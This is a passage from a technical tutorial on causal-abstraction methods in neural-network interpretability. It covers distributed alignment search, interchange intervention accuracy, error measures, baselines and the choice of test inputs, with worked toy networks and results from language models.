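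Real networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each MLP layer (a block that processes one position in the text at a time) computes 3,072 activations, which a matrix reduces to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues tested the model on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to record the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. A successful swap makes the model rate the wrong name as more likely than the right one. A 100% reduction in the table means that the swaps eliminated the right name's average advantage.

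| Activations replaced | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, whereas replacing one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when they took out the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. They conclude that the direction works mainly through a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and they regard it as genuine.

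### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation will often have a disconnected part too.

They try to show this with the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the neuron would count as an illusion.

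This calculation omits the rescaling step. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the swap gives the full effect of 5. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but it removes the difference. The suspect direction also passes, however, because its connected part points the same way. Wu and colleagues' broader complaint still holds in this example, since the test cannot distinguish the neuron that produces the effect from the direction that merely can. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the two directions. In a real model, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

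Wu and colleagues also object to the experiment on GPT-2. The model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, but intervening on the learned direction in the MLP layer flips at most 4.2% of answers. They would interpret such a low IIA as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half of the preference, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

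Much of the disagreement is about what the alignment is supposed to explain. The learned direction captures something real about how the network responds to interventions, which may be all that someone needs to steer the model. The result for the whole layer seems to me the strongest evidence about how the model ordinarily chooses a name. Copying everything the layer computed on the source did not move the answer towards the source's, so it is hard to believe that the layer normally carries this information to the output.

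### How the training objective inflates an effect

The direction in the residual stream raises a similar question, even though both sides might accept it. Intervening on that direction flipped 74.8% of answers, while replacing the entire residual stream flipped only 54.8%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how intervening on part of the stream can have a larger effect than replacing all of it.

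They compare learned subspaces with whole-state patching, which copies every activation at a site and requires no training. Their main result is that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together have an opposing effect.

In the copying network, the effects of the three perpendicular directions below add up exactly to the effect of replacing the whole hidden layer. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the total effect is to raise the output by 4.

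| Direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |

Other directions have larger effects. The most effective one raises the output by about 8.3, roughly twice the effect of the whole layer, while the two directions perpendicular to it together lower the output by about 4.3. A search that rewards larger effects will move towards the most effective direction, even though that direction isolates the input no better than the third neuron does.

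Cross-entropy, the usual loss in DAS, gives such a reward because it keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has moved the output as far as changing the entire input would. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the effect of changing the entire input the total effect, and measure it as a change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They mostly test at the readout, the final state before the output, where patching the whole state produces exactly the total effect.

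Across fourteen models, DAS with cross-entropy produced effects well beyond the total effect on almost all tasks. For a movie-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average effect over 100 test pairs was 3.0 times the total effect, and across six small models it ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 times. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss, to a squared error that is smallest when the swap produces the total effect, and the learned effects came close to the total. Since the networks and the class of maps were the same, most of the excess must come from the loss.

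Inside the networks, cross-entropy DAS also scored higher than whole-state patching at most sites, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. In published results on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to inflation rather than to DAS finding a better place.

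IIA partly hides the problem because a swap that barely flips the answer and one that overshoots threefold each count as one match. Inflation raises IIA only on pairs where a swap of ordinary strength would have left the wrong answer ranked first, so a researcher who records only matches may miss it.

### Several alignments and algorithms can pass every test

The copying network also shows that more than one site can get a perfect score. The third neuron and the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (0, 2, 1)/√5 all pass every interchange intervention for a variable that stores x. A direction (a, b, c) of length one passes whenever (a + c)(2b + c) = 1. Infinitely many directions satisfy this equation, so even restricting the search to single directions in a layer of three neurons doesn't leave a unique answer.

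The algorithm can be ambiguous too. A variable could store both objects in the first pair, instead of whether they are equal, and leave the comparison to the last step. Copying the stored pair from a source gives the same output as copying Y1, for every base and every source. The two algorithms therefore have the same IIA at any site in any network.

According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

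Further tests can sometimes narrow the choice. After finding a site for Y1, Geiger and colleagues searched inside it for a subspace that stored the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 0.50, no better than guessing, so the network seems to store the comparison itself. They ran the same check on BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. A variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", had an IIA of 1.00 in one layer. But inside its site they found a subspace for the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the site stores the two words and not the relation between them, although the IIA of 1.00 alone would have suggested the opposite.

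### Checks for a learned alignment

Before running the search, a researcher can guard against many of these problems by writing down the layers to be searched, the class of maps, the number of coordinates for each variable, the loss and the number of random starts. Each of these choices can change the score. A researcher who reports the best of many sites should also apply a statistical correction.

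She should then test the alignment on inputs that differ in kind from those used in the search. Suppose she studies the shortcut network using only triangles and squares, which give 16 inputs and 256 ordered pairs. Neuron E is a perfect site for Y1 on all 256 pairs, because the network fails only on bases that begin with two pentagons. New combinations of familiar objects are a weaker test, since even untrained Pythia models got perfect scores on unseen examples.

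Running the same search on an untrained network shows how high an IIA the method can reach when the network has learned no algorithm. This control needs the same architecture, map class, site size and training budget. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks, it could not raise the IIA in small ones, but it began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. An IIA of 92% on the trained network is therefore much better evidence if the control scores 50% than if it scores over 80%, as it did with Sutter and colleagues' most complex map.

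Another control is to search for a wrong algorithm, which must solve the task but predict different outputs under some swaps. Storing the whole first pair would therefore be useless as a rival to Y1. The identity algorithm from the earlier comparison meets this requirement, and rotations scored only 0.52 for it. However, a low score on this control alone can be misleading. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps also scored only about 50% for the identity algorithm, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity, yet the same kind of map did well on an untrained network, so running both controls would have revealed the problem.

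Finally, she should compare patching the learned site with patching the whole state in the same place. She needs tests for which the algorithm predicts the source's own answer. For Y1, these include the 81 × 9 = 729 tests in which base and source have the same second pair. In the other tests, replacing a whole layer can also change Y2, so a different result may be correct. She should measure log odds as well as matches to reveal overshooting. If patching the learned site has a much larger effect than patching the whole state, she can retrain the site with a loss aimed at the total effect and see whether the excess remains.

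## Measuring how far a network departs from an algorithm

Once a researcher has chosen an alignment, she can compare the network's state after each test, translated into the algorithm's terms, with the high-level state that the algorithm reaches by itself. To summarise the comparisons in one number, she must decide how to measure each discrepancy and how to combine the discrepancies. For IIA, each discrepancy is one if the outputs differ and zero if they match, and their average is the failure rate. Beckers and colleagues had already defined several other measures in 2019. By some of these, a network with an IIA of almost 90% is as far from the algorithm as possible.

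### Measuring one discrepancy

Beckers and colleagues illustrate their definitions with El Niño. The low-level model has variables for wind speed and sea surface temperature at each point on a grid of the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. Other researchers had built such a high-level model from data, and its predictions were informative but only roughly right. Beckers and colleagues think the same is true of high-level models in science generally.

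For a context u and a low-level intervention i, the discrepancy is

error(u, i) = d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

The two states inside the outer brackets are the results of the two routes in the exact definition, and d is a distance between high-level states. Beckers and colleagues require d to be a metric, which means that

- the distance between two states is zero if they are identical, and only then;
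- the distance from one state to another is the same in both directions;
- a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route.

Otherwise the choice of d is up to the researcher. In the climate example it could be the difference between two temperatures.

Older measures compare two causal models by counting the pairs of variables on which they differ. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs whose connecting arrow differs between the models' diagrams. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs for which intervening on one variable affects the other differently. Beckers and colleagues object that the second measure ignores the size of the difference and considers interventions on only one variable at a time, although telling two models apart can require intervening on several at once. It also requires both models to have the same variables, but a network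 and an algorithm have different ones.

### From the worst case to averages

The strictest measure in the 2019 paper (Definition 3.2) is the largest discrepancy over all contexts and all allowed interventions:

worst-case error = max over u and i of error(u, i)

The original definition also takes a minimum over the input map τ_U, which I discuss below. If the worst-case error is at most α, the high-level model is a "τ-α approximate abstraction" of the low-level one. With α = 0.5 degrees, for instance, the climate model would be wrong by at most half a degree for every context and intervention.

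One freak context can ruin this measure. If we know how probable each context is, we can average over contexts and take the maximum over interventions only (Definition 4.4):

expected error = max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) · error(u, i)

An average can still conceal something important. Suppose one climate model is wrong by 0.1 degrees in every context, while another is exactly right in 99% of contexts and wrong by 10 degrees in the rest. Both have an expected error of 0.1 degrees. For people who care mainly about large mistakes, Beckers and colleagues define the probability of a discrepancy of at least β (Definition 4.2):

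probability of a serious error = max over i of Pr(error(u, i) ≥ β)

With β set to 1 degree, the first model scores 0 and the second 1%. The paper gives this definition for two models that differ only in their equations, and notes that the version for abstraction is analogous.

All three measures use the worst low-level intervention, and this can be unreasonable too. Many arrangements of hot and cold air give a room an average temperature of 70°F. In one of them, a corner is extremely hot and the rest of the room is frozen. A model of room temperature would predict badly there, but nobody heats a room that way, and a heater with a fan will usually spread the warmth fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that a high-level intervention j takes the form of a particular low-level intervention i (Definition 4.7). The measure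 then averages over these forms as well as over contexts (Definition 4.8):

error averaged over implementations = max over j of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) · error(u, i)

The maximum is now over high-level interventions, such as "set the room to 70°F" or "set Y1 to True". IIA averages over those too, instead of taking the maximum.

### One network, four errors

A small network for hierarchical equality shows how much these steps matter. Its site for Y1 is a single neuron with three possible values:

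- 0 if the first two objects are different;
- 1 if they are two triangles or two pentagons;
- 2 if they are two squares.

The later layers treat the first pair as equal only if the neuron is at 1, and they handle the second pair correctly. The network therefore gives the wrong answer on the 9 inputs that begin with two squares and the right answer on the other 72.

The value map translates both 1 and 2 into True, because the algorithm's Y1 is True whenever the neuron has either value. A pair of squares needs its own activation, because there would be no proper value map if the squares shared the value 0 with the unequal pairs.

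Suppose all 81 inputs are equally likely, the only interventions are swaps at the site for Y1, and the error is one if the outputs differ and zero if they match. We translate each input into the shapes it stands for. Copying a 2 into the site sets Y1 to True in the algorithm, but the network's later layers compute the output as if the first pair were unequal. Since the right answer always depends on Y1, the network is wrong for every base input. Copying a 0 or a 1 never causes an error.

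This gives the following errors:

1. The worst-case error is 1, because at least one test fails.
2. The expected error is also 1. The worst intervention sets the neuron to 2, and it fails for all 81 bases.
3. The error averaged over implementations is 1/3. Of the 27 sources that set Y1 to True, 9 begin with two squares and therefore set the neuron to 2.
4. The failure rate is 1/9. Only a third of all sources set Y1 to True, and a third of those fail. The other sources, which set Y1 to False, never fail.

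In the full count, 9 × 81 = 729 of the 6,561 tests fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 88.9%. The probability of a serious error is 1 for any β between 0 and 1, because an error can only be 0 or 1.

The earlier shortcut network has a similar IIA but does much better on one of the other measures. It fails only when the base begins with two pentagons and the source has an unequal first pair.

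| Measure | Bases | Forms of one high-level intervention | High-level interventions | Two-squares network | Shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | Worst | Worst | Worst | 1 | 1 |
| Expected error | Average | Worst | Worst | 1 | 1/9 |
| Averaged over implementations | Average | Average | Worst | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Failure rate (1 − IIA) | Average | Average | Average | 1/9 | 2/27 |

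In the two-squares network, all the failures come from copying one activation, and copying it fails every time. In the shortcut network, no single intervention fails for more than 9 of the 81 bases. Someone who planned to set Y1 to True by copying the activation for two squares would want to know this, but she couldn't learn it from an IIA of 88.9%.

An average can't be larger than the maximum of the same numbers, so with the same errors and probabilities the values never rise as we go down the table. The failure rate is therefore a lower bound on the other three. With this distance, a single failure makes the worst-case error 1, so we can only use it to check whether the network passed every test. It is more informative when discrepancies can have different sizes.

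### Why the input map has to be fixed

Beckers and colleagues define each measure as the minimum error over all surjective maps τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts, rather than fixing the translation of the inputs in advance. When contexts have probabilities, the map must also turn the low-level distribution into the high-level one. They use the best map because, they explain, it "does not play a major role".

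This is reasonable in the climate example, where the contexts are unmeasured influences and nobody knows which high-level context corresponds to which low-level one. But a neural network's context is its input, and we know what each input represents. If we could choose the map freely, we could pair the input (square, square, triangle, pentagon) with any other row of shapes.

A network could answer True on 45 of the 81 inputs, chosen at random, and the algorithm also answers True on 45. Without interventions, we could pair the network's True inputs with the algorithm's True inputs, and likewise for False, and the error would be zero even though the network had learned nothing about equality.

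Interventions make it harder to reduce the error by mislabelling inputs, but they don't always prevent it. In the two-squares network, the best input map reduces the expected error from 1 to 41/81, or about 51%, solely by mapping 40 of the inputs to inputs whose second pair is of the opposite kind (equal instead of unequal, or the reverse). On those 40, the network and the algorithm now agree when the neuron is set to 2, but disagree when it is set to 0 or 1. Mapping more inputs this way would give the interventions at 0 and 1 the largest error.

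This problem doesn't come up in the theory of Geiger and colleagues, where the alignment fixes the translation of the inputs.

Using the best input map also causes a problem for probabilistic models. Beckers and colleagues define exact abstraction for these models by comparing distributions, so the two routes must produce the same probabilities after each intervention. Proposition 4.5 states that the expected error is zero if and only if this holds. Under the definitions as printed, however, exact abstraction does not guarantee zero expected error. Suppose the context is a fair coin toss and each model has a switch and a lamp. In the high-level model, the lamp is on if the coin shows heads. The low-level model does the same when the switch is off, but when the switch is on, its lamp is on for tails instead. The lamp is on half the time in both models for either switch position, so the distributions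 match. But an input map that keeps heads as heads is wrong on every toss with the switch on, and one that swaps heads and tails is wrong on every toss with the switch off. The expected error is therefore 1. IIA compares the models run by run, so it would also detect the difference.

### The general form, and IIA as a special case

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give a general recipe for such measures (Definition 41). Besides τ and ω, the researcher chooses three things:

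- Sim, a function that compares two high-level states and returns a number;
- P, a probability distribution over the interventions that have a translation;
- S, a statistic that summarises the resulting numbers, such as their mean or maximum.

The measure is

S over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(M_L(i)), M_H(ω(i)))

where i includes the input. If the result is above a cutoff η, the high-level model is an "η-approximate abstraction" of the low-level one.

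Their example is a model that adds whole numbers and a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten. We can translate between them by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. (The paper's formula takes remainders instead, which leads to the same result.) The exact sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. It is wrong by 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, and it is right otherwise. If all combinations are equally likely, the mean error is 4.5, the maximum is 10, and the probability of any error is 45%. Each of these three statistics is a possible choice of S.

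In this example a lower number is better, so a cutoff would have to be an upper limit. Geiger and colleagues call Sim a distance but define the cutoff as if Sim were a similarity, so readers have to check which kind of function a paper uses before interpreting its threshold.

IIA follows from three choices (Definition 48). Sim is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, P is a distribution over interchange interventions, and S is the mean. The mean of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

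IIA = Σ_i P(i) · Sim(i) = the probability that the outputs match

With equal probabilities, this is the fraction from earlier. The definition also allows unequal probabilities, and changing P can change the score for the same network.

In work on DAS, an algorithm with an IIA of α is called an "α-on-average" approximate abstraction of the network, so an IIA of 0.92 makes it a 0.92-on-average abstraction. This α is the share of interventions that succeed, so a higher value means a closer match. Beckers and colleagues use α the opposite way, as a limit on the error.

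The general form covers the worst-case error if S is the maximum and P gives every allowed intervention some probability. The expected error and the error averaged over implementations are harder to fit into this form because they average some comparisons and take the maximum over others. S must therefore depend on which intervention produced each number, not only on the distribution of successes and failures. For example, a network whose 729 failures were spread evenly over all the values at its site would have the same distribution as the two-squares network, but its expected error would be 1/9 instead of 1.

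The recipe also covers measures that involve no internal states. LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. Its fidelity score is the average distance between the two models' outputs on a set of nearby inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that this is a special case of their definition in which every intervention sets only the input. A paper can therefore report an "approximate abstraction" without testing anything inside the network, depending on the choice of P.

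According to Geiger and colleagues, the right measure depends on the situation, and some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while others matter less. One could give the safety-critical inputs more weight in P, or use the maximum for them and the mean for the rest.

### Measures that use probabilities or a loss

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, but IIA uses only the top answer. Several alternatives take the probabilities into account. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

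KL(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

If p is the algorithm's distribution over outputs and q is the network's, the KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero when the two are identical and grows as q gives less probability to outputs that are likely under p. The algorithm for hierarchical equality gives its answer a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log q(answer). This is the cross-entropy loss that DAS minimises.

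The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the network's distribution first, it is infinite if the network gives the other answer any probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by averaging the two distributions and taking the mean of the KL divergences from each one to that average. It doesn't depend on the order, and with base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1.

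The table shows these measures for a single test with two possible answers. Both divergences are in bits.

| Network's probability for the algorithm's answer | Match for IIA | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | No | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | No | 6.64 | 0.96 |

Under IIA, the first two rows count the same and the middle two count as opposites. The divergences for the middle two rows are close, which better describes how the network responded. But a network that always agrees with the algorithm and is never certain has a perfect IIA and a positive divergence on every test. A divergence therefore measures the network's confidence as well as its agreement, and a few confident mistakes can dominate the KL divergence. A researcher who wants to know whether the network makes the same decisions as the algorithm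 may reasonably prefer IIA.

Another measure is how much an intervention harms the network's performance. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. To test Y1, the experimenter picks a base, draws a random source with the same value of Y1, and copies the site's activation from the source into the base run. If the site encodes only whether the first pair is equal, the network's answer should stay the same. The full method does this throughout the network and also replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. The result is the share of the original performance that remains. Geiger and colleagues point out that the experimenter never intervenes on the algorithm and uses it only to select sources.

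Measuring only the change in average performance can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose we scrub only the site for Y1 in the two-squares network. Before scrubbing, the network is wrong on the 9 inputs that begin with two squares, a ninth of the total. Afterwards, each of the 27 inputs with an equal first pair has a 1/3 chance of receiving the activation for two squares, so the expected share of wrong answers is 27/81 × 1/3, again a ninth. The hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score if we measure the change in accuracy. It also gets one if we measure the change in average loss, whichever loss function we use, because each activation occurs with each kind of second pair as often as before.

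Individual answers do change in 4/27 of the runs, or 14.8%. A wrong answer becomes right if the base begins with two squares and the source with two triangles or two pentagons, and a right answer becomes wrong in the reverse case. An experimenter would discover the problem by comparing each scrubbed answer with the network's original answer, but would miss it by comparing only the two averages.

### Zero error without exact abstraction

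Beckers and colleagues state that the worst-case error is zero if and only if the high-level model is an exact τ-abstraction of the low-level one (Proposition 3.3). If the largest discrepancy is zero, then all of them are, and a metric is zero only for identical states. The two routes therefore always lead to the same state, which is the condition for exact abstraction.

The argument doesn't work for IIA, because agreement on outputs isn't a metric on full states. In hierarchical equality, the answer is True when Y1 and Y2 are both True or both False. These two states are different, but their outputs match, so the discrepancy between them is zero.

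Beckers and colleagues give an example close to this problem. In it, a distance gives each variable a weight, and a researcher who isn't interested in gender gives it a weight of zero. Two states that differ only in gender then have a distance of zero, so this distance isn't a metric by their definition, and Proposition 3.3 doesn't apply to it. IIA in effect gives every variable except the output a weight of zero.

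Comparing full states in the two-squares network, with an error of one for any difference, would give the same four errors as before. The site for Y1 always translates into the value that Y1 has in the algorithm, so only the output can be wrong.

But a network can pass every interchange intervention and still fail the exact claim. Take another network for logical AND, with inputs p and q that are 1 for True and 0 for False. It has three hidden neurons:

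h1 = p

r = ReLU(p − h1)

h2 = ReLU(q − r)

The network outputs True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. We match h1 to the algorithm's variable for p and h2 to its variable for q, and leave r unmapped. On ordinary inputs, h1 equals p, so r is zero and h2 equals q, and the network's output is always correct.

If the base is (True, True) and we copy p from a source where it is False, then in the algorithm p becomes False, q stays True, and the answer is False. In the network, h1 falls to 0, which raises r to 1 and lowers h2 to 0. The network's answer is also False, so this counts as a match under IIA. But h2 now translates to "q is False" while q is still True in the algorithm, so the algorithm wrongly implies that changing p does not affect q.

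No swap in this network makes the error visible in the output. Whenever r switches h2 off, h1 is 0, so the answer is False regardless of h2. If the experimenter also replaces h2, she overwrites the wrong value before it can have an effect. The IIA is therefore 100% for swaps of p, of q and of both together, although the full-state error is not zero. To find the error, she would have to read h2 after swapping p and compare it with the algorithm's q.

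The other direction of the proposition still holds. If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, their full states agree after every allowed intervention, so their outputs agree too and the IIA is 100%.

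## Choosing the inputs and interventions to test

The definition of IIA includes P, the probability of each intervention in the test. The score therefore depends on the network, the algorithm, the alignment and the test population (the interventions and their probabilities). P covers more than the intervention distribution of Beckers and colleagues, which concerns only the low-level forms of one high-level intervention. With the same algorithm and site, the shortcut network's score for Y1 can be anything from 66.7% to 100%, depending on the population.

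To define a test population, a researcher has to decide

- which base inputs to use, and how often each appears;
- which source inputs to use;
- whether to draw the source independently of the base or choose it to suit the base;
- which variables to replace;
- how many variables to replace at once;
- whether to drop inputs that the network gets wrong.

### When base and source are the same input

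If every test uses the same input as both base and source, IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note, and the choice of site makes no difference. The shortcut network solves the task, so it scores 100% on these tests with neuron E as the site for Y1, and would also score 100% with a neuron that has no effect on the later layers.

In hierarchical equality, only 81 of the 6,561 tests for Y1 use the same input as both base and source. Removing them barely lowers the shortcut network's score, from 92.6% to 92.5%. Such tests matter more for the AND network of Geiger and colleagues, which has only four inputs. That network passes 26 of 32 tests, for an IIA of 81.25%. Eight of the 32 use the same input as base and source, and the network passes all eight. Without them, it passes 18 of 24, or 75%.

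Some of the remaining tests are also more demanding than others. The swap should change the algorithm's answer in only eight of the 32 tests. The network passes the four in which True should become False and fails the four in which False should become True. Its other two failures occur in tests where the answer should stay True.

Suppose the researcher had matched both variables to neurons that the later layers ignore. The interventions would never change the network's answer, so it would be right in the 24 tests where the answer should stay the same, and the IIA would be 75%. The actual alignment is only 6.25 points better. If we leave out the tests with identical inputs, the ignored neurons would score 16/24, or 66.7%, compared with 75% for the actual alignment.

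### The no-effect baseline

The no-effect baseline is the IIA of a site whose replacement never changes the network's output. We can calculate this baseline for Y1 in hierarchical equality without running the network if the network solves the task and all inputs are equally likely. The first pair is equal in a third of the inputs. Base and source therefore both have an equal first pair in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the tests, and both have an unequal one in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In both cases, the swap replaces Y1 with the value it already had, so the answer should stay the same. The baseline is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, or 55.6%.

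In the other 4/9, which is 2,916 tests, Y1 changes and so should the answer. A site with no effect fails all of them.

If q is the share of tests in which the swap should change the algorithm's answer, then

IIA = q × IIA(output should change) + (1 − q) × IIA(output should not change)

If a network solves the task, a site that has no effect on the output scores 0 on the first term's tests and 1 on the second term's, so the baseline is 1 − q. The next table applies the formula to networks from the earlier sections, with q = 4/9.

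| Site for Y1 | Output should change | Output should not change | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Shortcut network, neuron P | 16.7% | 100% | 63.0% |
| Two-squares network | 83.3% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Shortcut network, neuron E | 83.3% | 100% | 92.6% |

Neuron P, which detects two pentagons, scores 63.0% overall but passes only a sixth of the tests in which the answer should change. Neuron E and the site in the two-squares network do equally well on those tests, so their overall scores differ only because of the tests in which the swap should not change the answer.

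The baseline depends heavily on how the inputs are generated. With n shapes instead of three, and each object drawn at random, q would be 2(n − 1)/n². The baseline is 82% with 10 shapes and 98% with 100, because two random objects are almost never equal with 100 shapes and Y1 is nearly always False. An IIA of 98% on such a test set would be no evidence for the proposed site.

Researchers can avoid this by making equal pairs more common. If half of the pairs are equal, q is 1/2 and the baseline for Y1 is 50%.

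### Baselines in a language model

Different algorithms for the same task can have different baselines, even on the same inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, asked Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes if a price was between two given amounts and no otherwise. They tested four algorithms that all solve this task. To measure the baselines, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one, which gave these approximate scores:

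| What the algorithm's variables store | Random rotation | Best learned site |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Both limits | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the higher baselines to how often the swaps change the right answer. In raw IIA, the algorithm with two yes-or-no variables beats the one that stores both limits by 14 points. The gap grows to 24 points when each algorithm is measured against its own baseline, since the first is 36 points above its baseline and the second is 12 points above.

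A site can also score fairly high by making the network always give the same answer. When Wu and colleagues searched a language model with random weights, the scores ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the position in the text. Always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66%. Some of the learned sites did little more than push the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. In hierarchical equality, a site that made the network always answer True would score 55.6%, the same as a site with no effect. The always-True site would pass half of the tests in which the answer should change, so a score above zero on those tests does not show that a site carries Y1.

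### Sites that carry too much

Replacing the whole first hidden layer transfers all the information the later layers receive about the input, so the network gives the source's answer. Whether this counts as a success depends on the pair of inputs. The table divides the 6,561 tests for Y1 by which of the original answers the algorithm should give after the swap, assuming that the networks solve the task.

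| Algorithm's answer after the swap | Tests | No effect | Whole layer replaced | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as base and source | 2,025 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same as base only | 1,620 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Same as source only | 1,620 | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Different from both | 1,296 | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| All tests | 6,561 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 92.6% |

Only the 1,296 tests in the fourth row exclude both trivial explanations. To pass them, the network has to combine the source's first pair with the base's second pair. The first worked example of a swap was a test of this kind.

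### How published studies pair their inputs

In some studies, the expected answer is always the source's own. This is true of the tasks used by Tanyel and Ayvaz, who note that patching the whole state at the readout then scores exactly the network's accuracy on the source inputs. A high IIA on such pairs is compatible with a site that contains the entire input. Pairs that differ in only one respect can have the same weakness. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a model that has to name the largest of several numbers, and one of its examples pairs (99, 61) with (12, 61). Copying the 99 into the second prompt recreates the first prompt, so the algorithm's answer is simply the first prompt's answer. (The model actually answered 12.)

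*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs for which the expected answer differs from the original one, so every pair tests whether the site matters. This makes q equal to 1, and a site with no effect scores zero if the original answers are correct. But with only two possible answers, this choice would create another loophole, because a site whose replacement always flipped the answer would score 100%. Such a site would score only 44.4% if all pairs in hierarchical equality were used. The loophole is much smaller when the model chooses among many words, because a random change of answer will rarely produce the right one.

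Arithmetic makes it easy to construct pairs with an expected answer that neither input would give. An example in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) has an algorithm that adds three numbers and stores the sum of the first two. The base is (4, 2, 8), with a stored sum of 6 and an answer of 14. The source is (3, 9, 7), with a stored sum of 12 and an answer of 19. Copying the 12 into the base run should give 12 + 8 = 20. (The paper misprints the source's stored sum as 11, which makes its later figures one too low.)

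*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that processes images and text. In one example, the intermediate value is 2 in the base and 12 in the source, and the next step in the base is to add 3. Putting the source's 12 into the base should give 15, while the source's own answer is 11. Across 384 interventions, the model never gave the predicted answer, although 13 answers changed. Counting every change as a success would have made this negative result look weakly positive.

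The base and source inputs can be constructed together rather than drawn independently. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) starts with a random target sequence and makes two damaged copies. Each position in the base has a 50% chance of being replaced with a random token, and the source has random tokens in all the other positions. Copying the intact positions from the source into the base should therefore make the network produce the target. For a sequence of four tokens, 14 of the 16 possible patterns of damage require the network to combine parts of both inputs. This makes the test demanding, but the base and source are related in a way that two randomly chosen sequences would not be.

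Benchmarks also choose the pairs in advance so that every method is tested on the same pairs. For example, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, gives every input fixed partners. For multiple-choice questions, the partner may have its answers in a different order or labelled with different symbols. According to the paper, the choice of partner largely defines the task. A variable for the position of the right answer and a variable for its symbol can lead to different predictions under these changes, so a good score with one kind of partner does not guarantee a good score with the other.

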